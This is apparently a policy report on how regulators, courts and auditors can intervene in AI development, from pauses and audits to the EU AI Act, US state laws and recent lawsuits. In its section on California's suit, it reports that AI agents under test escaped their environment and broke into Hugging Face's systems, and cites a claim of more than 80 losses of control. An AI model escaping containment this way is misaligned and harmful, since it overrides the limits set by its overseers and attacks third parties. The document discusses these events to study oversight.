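The steps are ordered by how much they interrupt the developer's work, from least to most. This isn't always the order of cost, since delaying a major model for six months can cost more than withdrawing a minor product for a day. An outsider doesn't have to try the mild steps first. If an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers, sending the developer a question with a five-day deadline would let the harm continue.

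Suppose an auditor finds that hiring software rejects 30% of qualified applicants over 50 and 20% of equally qualified younger ones. The auditor asks the developer to explain the difference within five days, and the developer traces it to a rule that favours recent training courses. The oversight body gives the developer 30 days to remove the rule. It also requires a person to review every rejection of an applicant over 50 until a new test shows a difference of less than 2 percentage points. If the software fails the test, the body delays the next version and the regulator bars employers from using the software to reject anyone automatically.

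Developers can prepare better if they know the triggers in advance. The simulated regulator in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) responds with low, medium or high force when the rate of incidents reaches 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25. In one mode, it must wait a set time before repeating a measure, but it can open an emergency investigation at any time. These numbers are simulation settings, and there is no evidence that they would suit a real regulator. The emergency exception is worth copying, because a serious incident may occur soon after a routine intervention.

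The design must also specify what happens when a deadline passes without an answer. Perez describes a British railway rule from 1898. A small explosive on the track warned a driver to stop, and if no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. An oversight body can apply the same principle by moving to a stronger step whenever a developer fails to respond, so that developers can't gain time by ignoring questions.

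Stopping development is the hardest step to enforce because training can continue in secret. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" based on control of AI chips. Licensing chips could block an unauthorised training run before it starts, while inspections and fines would address any runs that licensing failed to block. The proposal combines rules, verification and enforcement, on the grounds that developers would ignore unenforced rules and hide violations if nobody verified compliance.

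### From a failed audit to a lifted pause

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give the most detailed procedure for turning an audit result into a pause. They worry that staff at AI companies approve AI-generated work that no person understands. Under their proposal, auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI.

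If the staff misunderstand something minor, they receive a conditional pass, and a named manager must correct it by a deadline. If they fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, and a senior executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and must roll back affected releases and add safeguards.

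Bodkin and colleagues include rules that keep a company from waiting out the process. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work pauses under the same restrictions as after a failure. The restrictions also stay in force during an appeal unless the company remedies the problem first. A review board decides the appeal mainly from the record of the original meeting, so the staff can't use the delay to study. The pause ends when the auditors have verified the remedy.

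Enforcement is the weak point. The company's own research and engineering leaders would carry out the pause, while the auditors would only check whether they did. The review board could be a regulator or an internal team. If it were an internal team, outsiders would do the monitoring but the company would keep the power to pause development. A contract or law could close this gap by letting the auditors refer violations of the pause to a regulator.

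Aviation has a tested procedure for returning a stopped system to service. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second crash and before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing. The regulator set no date for the fleet's return. In November 2020, it allowed each aircraft to fly again once it had received specified corrections, including new software. As Perez points out, the return depended on proof that the risk was gone and did not have to wait for the accident investigation to end.

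A badly planned stop can itself cause harm. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left its locomotive switched off. With no engine supplying the air brakes, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, killing 47 people. A halted AI agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. A stop order should therefore specify what the developer must cancel, what it must temporarily keep running, and which records it must preserve.

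### Herrmann's six levels of intervention

Herrmann divides users' temporary interventions in a running AI system into six levels. Each level takes more mental effort than the one before, mainly because the user has to plan more.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Pauses the system or rejects its decision for now | Delays an order of goods until a storm has passed |
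| **2** | Takes over control or changes a single decision | Drives by hand through a construction site |
| **3** | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the current case | Lowers a car's speed on a scenic road |
| **4** | Changes a setting to find out what happens | Has a route planner avoid a road to see if deliveries get faster |
| **5** | Changes how the system will handle a future period or type of case | Holds back certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
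| **6** | Influences several connected processes, allowing for side effects | Delays several appliances in a smart home until the sun is out |

Herrmann contrasts all six levels with an emergency stop. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, because cars joining the road can trigger unwanted braking, and sometimes forget to switch it back on. A button that briefly suspended the assistant would avoid this danger. Emergency stops also tend to require a slow and costly restart, so people hesitate to use them and faulty processes keep running.

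Intervention also differs from reconfiguration, which changes a system permanently. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to one cup. The next person still gets the usual amount. If nearly everyone turns the knob, someone should change the standard setting.

Outsiders can use much of this. A regulator whose only power is to ban a product will probably hesitate to use it, as people hesitate to press an emergency stop, which is a reason to give it milder powers too. Repeated interventions of the same kind should lead to a permanent change, so an oversight body that keeps overturning similar hiring decisions should order the developer to change the software. Herrmann also wants users to record why they intervened and everyone affected to know when an intervention begins and ends. A public register of delays and restrictions could meet both requirements.

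Other parts of Herrmann's approach don't suit outside control of development. An automatic return to normal works for Herrmann's self-parking car, but a release that outsiders have delayed over a failed safety test shouldn't go ahead just because a timer has run out. Outsiders can't take over the work at level 2, since a regulator has no team to train the model in the developer's place. Herrmann also wants users to be able to undo an intervention quickly, but a company that halts a large training run may lose weeks of work.

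The mental effort needed to plan an intervention is also a poor measure of how forceful it is. Ordering a company to stop all training is simple to plan, like pressing pause at level 1, yet it is the strongest step in the earlier table. Adjusting the conditions on several connected products takes far more thought but interrupts much less. An oversight body can use the levels to estimate how much expertise an intervention needs, but not to decide how strong the evidence for it should be.

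Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions but did not test them in experiments. Nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind Herrmann describes, which makes its benefits hard to study.

### Being able to act and having something feasible to do

An outsider with the formal power to intervene may still be unable to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capability of the people who oversee an AI system from the feasibility of the intervention. Overseers are capable if they have the authority to act, the skill to do it, the willingness to take responsibility, and an accurate awareness of the situation. If several people share the job, they also have to coordinate. An intervention is feasible if it is available, addresses the risk, and doesn't take too much time, effort or money under the circumstances.

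Perez describes an accident that shows how capability can fail. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was within reach. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Intervention was feasible and everyone had the authority to intervene, but the riders probably either didn't know about the button or weren't willing to use it.

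An intervention may also be infeasible. Suppose a regulator has the authority and expertise to suspend software that reads brain scans, and knows that the software misses some bleeding. Forty hospitals rely on it at night, when they have no radiologist on duty. Suspending it at once could harm more patients than leaving it on. A rule requiring hospitals to keep a tested fallback would help with this problem, which training the regulator's staff would not solve.

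The designers of an intervention can therefore rehearse it and record where it fails. A rehearsal might reveal a capability problem, such as a monitor who doesn't know whom to call, or a feasibility problem, such as a developer who receives the order but needs three weeks to find every copy of the model. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework for people who oversee systems in use, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying the framework helped clarify roles and expose risks, but they did not measure whether it prevents harm.

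### Why monitoring needs consequences

Monitoring gives a developer little reason to behave differently if the developer can ignore the findings without consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) holds that accountability must include sanctions, though in the audit process it describes, the sanction is that auditors tell an audience what they found. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined responses to AI incidents and found that punishment was possible but relatively limited in scope and frequency.

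*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary game theory to study how checking and punishment work together. In its model, users and developers play a game repeatedly, and strategies that earn more tend to spread. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one, which an institution such as a regulator may penalize.

One type of user always adopts the system without checking it, and another never adopts it. A third checks in every round and leaves after finding the system unsafe. Two others start the same way but then check less often, one after several safe rounds in a row and the other after several unsafe ones. Bashir and colleagues treat this reduced checking as a measurable form of trust or distrust.

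In the main simulations, a user gains 4 points by adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 by adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 points from each adoption and gives up 0.5 to make a system safe. Each game lasts ten rounds. The table shows the average points per round for the three simplest types of user.

| User | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Always adopts** | User 4; developer 3.5 | User −0.8; developer 4 minus the penalty |
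| **Never adopts** | User 0; developer −0.5 | User 0; developer 0 |
| **Checks every round** | User 4 minus the cost of checking; developer 3.5 | User −0.08 minus the cost of checking; developer one tenth of 4 minus the penalty |

With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 from users who never check, more than the 3.5 it would earn by being safe. It earns only 0.39 from users who check and leave, because their departure already punishes it. When users don't check, only the penalty can deter the developer, so it must exceed the 0.5 that safety costs.

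The cost of checking determines how long users keep checking. With the penalty at 0.1 and a low checking cost, developers in the simulation quickly became safe. When a check cost 0.5, behaviour cycled: users stopped checking once developers were safe, developers exploited this, and users started checking again. When a check cost 1, most users stopped checking early on, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology.

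The mathematical analysis has three simple long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that users adopt anyway, and safe systems that users adopt. The safe outcome is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Even a large penalty doesn't guarantee it, because if unsafe systems have driven all users away, a developer that pays for safety gains no customers at first, and the market can stay unsafe.

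Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations in which players learned by trial and error. Safe development persisted at higher checking costs when players experimented more. When a check cost 2, safe development collapsed with fewer experiments, but 56% of developers still chose it with frequent ones.

The model leaves out much of what makes outside checks difficult. It assumes that all users are alike, all developers are alike, and everyone meets at random. It represents the regulator as a number and applies the penalty whenever someone adopts an unsafe system, as if the regulator always found out. Users in the model can leave, but a job applicant usually can't refuse an employer's software. Published audits could make checking easier for users who have a choice, while people without one depend more on penalties and on outsiders who can intervene for them.

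### How large the loss must be: an illustration

Suppose a developer gains an amount *c* by cutting safety work but loses an amount *s* if a monitor discovers the cut, which happens with probability *p*. If the developer cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, it does the safety work only if *p* × *s* is at least *c*.

Suppose a developer gains $20 million by cutting required work and has a 10% chance of being caught. To offset that gain, the loss if caught must reach $200 million, because a 10% chance of losing $200 million costs $20 million on average. The maximum fine for a first violation under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million. The expected loss is then $100,000, which leaves the developer $19.9 million ahead on average. Better monitoring can't make so small a fine sufficient, because the developer would still be $19 million ahead if every violation were caught.

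When the possible loss is large, better monitoring helps a great deal. If one in ten pieces of research at a company would fail a comprehension audit, a single random audit has a 10% chance of finding a failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that seven audits have about a 50% chance and 22 about a 90% chance. The necessary loss falls from $200 million with one audit to $40 million with seven and about $22 million with 22.

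Outsiders can also impose a loss by delaying a release. If a new model would earn $5 million a day and the developer can't recover the income it misses, a 40-day delay costs it $200 million. A delay also gives the developer time to do the missing work. For a company with only $50 million, a threatened fine of $200 million deters no more than one of $50 million. Outsiders can better protect the public from such a company by requiring evidence before release.

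Mistaken findings weaken deterrence. Suppose monitors wrongly penalize 2% of the developers that did the safety work. Doing the work then raises the chance of avoiding a penalty by only 8 percentage points, from 90% to 98%, so the loss needed to deter developers from skipping it rises from $200 million to $250 million. A good appeal procedure therefore protects innocent developers and gives developers a stronger reason to comply.

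Heavy penalties can encourage concealment too. Brundage and colleagues suggest a safe harbor that reduces penalties for developers who find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. For example, the penalty for an accidental violation might be $200 million if outsiders discover it and $5 million if the developer reports it. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the violation costs $20 million on average, so reporting is cheaper as long as repairs cost less than $15 million. The safe harbor has to exclude deliberate violations, or a developer could gain $20 million by skipping required work, then report itself and pay only $5 million.

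### Delay, knowledge and responsibility

Giving outsiders the power to intervene can delay useful systems. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez cites an analysis estimating that the halt led to the loss of roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. A court blocked the order, criticising the assumption that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued a second order with the same effect.

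A two-week delay that costs $30 million in lost benefits is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $3 billion accident by more than 1 percentage point. The drilling case supports limiting a stop to systems that share the fault, and using a milder step when one would work. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars over a driver-assistance feature by sending them a software update, and every car stayed on the road. The oversight body also needs deadlines. If the developer has supplied all the evidence and the body doesn't decide in time, the delay should end.

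Developers can misjudge a danger even though they probably know their systems better than any outsider. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, trained operators attributed several alarms to a familiar, harmless problem, and a leak of toxic gas killed four workers. An outsider can recognise a danger without knowing how to remove it, as aviation regulators did when they grounded the 737 MAX. The developer can then use its better knowledge to design the fix and prove that it works.

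Modern trains show how a system can accept alarms from many people without letting each of them stop it. If a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver receives a message and decides where to stop. This limits the harm from false alarms. One British operator recorded 219 deliberate ones in a year. But passengers need a response when they pull the alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground and passengers pulled the alarm. They perceived little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An AI oversight body could likewise accept warnings from anyone, reserve the decision to stop for a few qualified people, and promise a reply within a fixed time.

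Giving outsiders the power to intervene can also blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each rely on the other. They also warn that organisations may blame an overseer for failures the overseer had no real means to prevent. A developer could defend a harmful release by saying that the auditor had approved it. To prevent this, an oversight body can state that it does not object to a release instead of approving it, while the law keeps the developer liable for the system. The body should answer for its own decisions, such as ignoring strong evidence or ordering a stop without any. For each intervention, a public record should name the person who ordered it, the person at the developer who must carry it out, and the person who decides when it ends.

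## Who can intervene now, and how the powers have been used

As of December 2026, the European Commission has the most explicit power over AI models, because it can make a developer take one off the European market. New laws in three US states mostly require developers to disclose information. Officials who wanted more than disclosure have relied on older laws about privacy, consumer protection and public nuisance.

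### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | The Commission, through its AI Office | National authorities; usually the AI Office if one company made both the system and its underlying model |
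| **Demand information** | Anything needed to check compliance | Documentation and training data; source code as a last resort |
| **Evaluate** | Through a programming interface or the source code | When there is reason to suspect a risk |
| **Restrict or withdraw** | A request, backed by fines | An order, then a ban if the company doesn't comply |
| **In effect** | Since 2 August 2026 | Powers since 2 August 2026; most duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
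| **Known formal use** | None | None |

#### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate these developers, order corrections and impose fines a year later, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

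The European Commission would normally start with documents. *Article 91* lets it request a developer's records and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and set the deadline. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. Independent experts can do this on the Commission's behalf. The AI Office can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm across the EU), and a panel of independent scientists can prompt one by issuing an alert.

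Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer meet its basic duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A developer that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The developer has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

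Article 93 sets no timetable for emergencies and no conditions for returning a withdrawn model to the market. It concerns a model's availability on the market and does not mention halting a training run or a company's internal use of a model. The Commission might try to do either by requesting safeguards, but no court has decided whether it can. If a model is dangerous while its developer is still testing it, the Commission's right to information may therefore be more useful than its right to order a withdrawal.

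No formal evaluation, fine or withdrawal under these articles is publicly known. The European Commission says it tries "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first and uses its formal powers only when dialogue falls short. Dialogue can be quicker than a formal case, and developers may speak more openly. But outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked for or what a developer changed, so they can't judge whether this approach works.

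The AI Office may also have too few people to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

People outside the Commission can alert it to problems, but they can't compel it to act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for people who work with AI developers, and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A hiring-software company that suspects its model supplier of hiding a fault, for example, could use the last of these.

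#### Inspecting a developer's own products

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A typical example is a chatbot run by the company that trained its model. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can also appoint outside auditors and order a company to preserve data.

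A company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order risks a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The company can also offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. The AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments or is found to have supplied misleading information.

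The right to enter premises applies only within the Union, while many leading developers train their models in the United States. The procedure can also be slow. When a national authority suspects a violation and asks the AI Office to look into it, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. At its recent pace, Google DeepMind could release about ten models in that time.

#### High-risk systems

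The July amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

National authorities already have a procedure for dealing with dangerous systems. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Either measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.

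Until December 2027, however, an authority has few rules to enforce against hiring software. If it learns that a program rejects qualified older applicants more often than younger ones, it can't order a correction under the Act's requirements on training data, because those requirements don't apply yet. In the meantime, applicants have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

Once the duties apply, Article 74 will give authorities full access to the documentation and data used to develop a high-risk system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 83 also lets them restrict or withdraw a system over missing paperwork, for example if it has not been registered.

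Some systems may never come under these rules. A hiring program on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer who wants an outside check on older software should therefore write one into the contract.

The Act's bans and transparency rules are already enforceable. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered systems that generate sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this rule even if it didn't intend its product to make such images, provided that they are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

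Officials used existing laws to act against such images before the ban. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, after images of this kind made with the chatbot Grok appeared on the social network X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California demanded that Grok's developer immediately stop the creation and distribution of the material, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

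### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force | Publish and report | Independent audit | Can officials stop a release? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not required | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; protection for safety staff who report dangers |
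| **New York, RAISE Act** | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required | No | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; no whistleblower protection of its own |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | 1 January 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states | Every year from 2028 | No known power | First state law to require such audits |

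California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't follow it. But each developer writes its own framework. A company that promises a thorough test before every release risks a fine if it skips one, and it can reduce that risk by promising less. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, which gives outsiders something to check even if the framework is weak.

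Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, and a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Engineers in other departments may not be protected, even if they discover the same danger. New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, but the state's general labour law gives some protection to employees who report a danger to public health or safety.

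The audits in Illinois will let outsiders examine a developer every year, but their value will depend on the auditors' access and independence. Annual audits will also be too infrequent to cover every release.

Legislators have considered stronger powers. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo independent audits and be able to shut down their models. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. Supporters of disclosure laws argue that officials don't yet know enough to decide which models are safe. But under these laws, officials who learn of a serious danger before a release have no specific power to delay it.

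Federal legislators are debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. For now, anyone who wants to stop a release in the United States has to persuade the developer to hold it back or a court to block it under more general law.

### Italy restricts ChatGPT

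On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used general data protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.

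The order concerned data, but OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without processing any, so the company blocked access from Italy. It had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

On 11 April, the Garante set conditions for lifting the restriction. By 30 April, OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and show it to users before they signed up
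- base its use of data for training on consent or legitimate interest, not on its contract with users
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to this use and have false information corrected or erased
- ask Italian users to confirm their age

Some measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had until 15 May to start a public information campaign, until 31 May to submit a plan for a stronger age check, and until 30 September to have that check running.

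OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. It had published a fuller notice, added an age confirmation, and given people throughout Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false information inside the model, so it offered to delete the information instead. The Garante accepted that correction was technically impossible for the time being.

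The Garante's order has most of the features of a good intervention. A named authority acted on stated grounds, the developer knew what it had to do, and the restriction ended before the full investigation did. The changes also benefited people outside Italy. But the Garante could enforce only data protection law, so its conditions would not have covered a model that helped people carry out cyberattacks but did not misuse personal data.

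In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days after the block, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block rose. A short restriction can therefore disrupt people who rely on a service without keeping determined users away.

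The later proceedings took much longer. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the 2023 data breach to it, had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent, and had not checked users' ages properly. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

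The annulment did not undo the changes OpenAI had made three years earlier, which were the case's main practical effect. A developer with more time and money than the authority might contest a fine for years, but being unable to offer its product gives it a reason to comply quickly.

Italy would now find it harder to repeat its case against OpenAI. The company had no European headquarters in 2023, so any national authority could act. It has since established one in Ireland, so the Irish authority now leads on cross-border cases under European data protection rules. Other authorities can still take urgent temporary measures in their own countries.

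### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers who use automated software to assess job applicants. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the auditor divides 30 by 40 and reports an impact ratio of 0.75. Employers must publish the ratio, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum or require them to stop using software with a low ratio. An applicant who wanted to force a change would have to rely on discrimination law. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would miss software that rejects too many qualified older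 people.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose recruiters can overrule the software might conclude that the law doesn't apply. Others may not use such software at all. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell these employers apart from one that is breaking the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

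The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about such software in two years. When the auditors called 311, the city's information line, to ask about the software, three quarters of their test calls did not reach the right department.

The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors had no more legal power than the department, so the difference probably lies in how closely each looked. A low number of violations can therefore be misleading if nobody checks the inspectors.

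Instead of waiting for complaints, a city inspector could search job sites for employers without a published audit, ask each one what software it uses, and decide whether the law applies. Requiring employers to register their software would save the inspector much of this work.

The fines are also small. An employer faces up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, though each day of use can count as a separate violation. If a year of violations carried $300,000 in fines and the chance of discovery were 1%, the expected fine would be $3,000, which may be less than an audit costs.

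### California sues OpenAI

California's suit is meant to change how a developer tests its models, before they become products. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened a formal investigation in August and then served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

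Bonta sued on 16 November. In California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the allegations in more detail:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while it experimented with its models.
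- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight.
- It has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state attributes to OpenAI.

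The state relies on two general laws. California's unfair competition law prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community at large or interferes with its use of property. The complaint's title does not cite SB 53, whose main sanction is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The general laws also allow a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates.

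California's suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction, civil penalties and abatement, which means removing the danger. According to Reuters, Bonta said the court order should make OpenAI develop and test its models safely and pay for its violations. The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up profits from the practices in question.

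OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. The company had also promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

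The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. California says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the judge to compel OpenAI to hand over documents and make staff testify, which would give outsiders access they didn't get through the investigation.

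The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court had ruled on the allegations. Similar cases can take many years. California counties and cities sued paint makers in 2000 for promoting lead paint the companies knew was dangerous. The local governments won on public nuisance grounds, but the companies did not agree to a $305 million settlement until 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state shows that the danger is urgent.

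A court would also need help to supervise AI development. An order to "test safely" would be hard to enforce, because the parties could disagree about what it requires. The judge could instead order specific steps, such as cutting test environments off from the internet and alerting staff when an agent tries to leave them. An independent monitor could check that the developer follows these steps and report to the court.

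California had already used a different power to influence OpenAI, its authority to protect charitable assets. Bonta's office used that authority to negotiate terms when the company changed its corporate structure in October 2025. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), these included concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Under the terms, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The state thus used outside power to strengthen an internal control. A year later, the state alleged in court that OpenAI's internal culture put growth before safety.

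Other states are using general laws against finished products. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. If the courts disagree about what OpenAI must change, it could face conflicting orders. A single national standard would be easier for developers to follow, but a weak one could leave states unable to respond to harm.

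### When outside power serves other ends

An outsider with power over a developer may use it for reasons other than protecting the public. Critics of outside intervention can point to the US Department of Defense, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. Such a designation restricts the use of a company's products in government contracts. It goes further than a decision not to buy because it can also affect other contractors.

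The dispute began over how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

The government holds that elected officials and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military unit that depends on an AI system needs to know that the supplier won't alter or restrict it during an operation.

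Anthropic regards the designation as punishment for stating its views on the safe use of AI. The Pentagon could have bought a different model if it disliked the terms. Supply-chain rules protect the government against sabotage and hidden access by adversaries, which are quite different from a supplier openly asking for limits in a contract.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the action taken under one law. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other while it considered the case.

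The final rulings also differed. In August, the California court found that the designation it reviewed was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

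Both rulings can be in force at once because each concerns a different law. They protected Anthropic only partly, since one court found that the government had retaliated unlawfully but a designation remained in place under the other law. A company in this position may lose customers long before a final judgment, so courts need the power to suspend an order while the case is pending.

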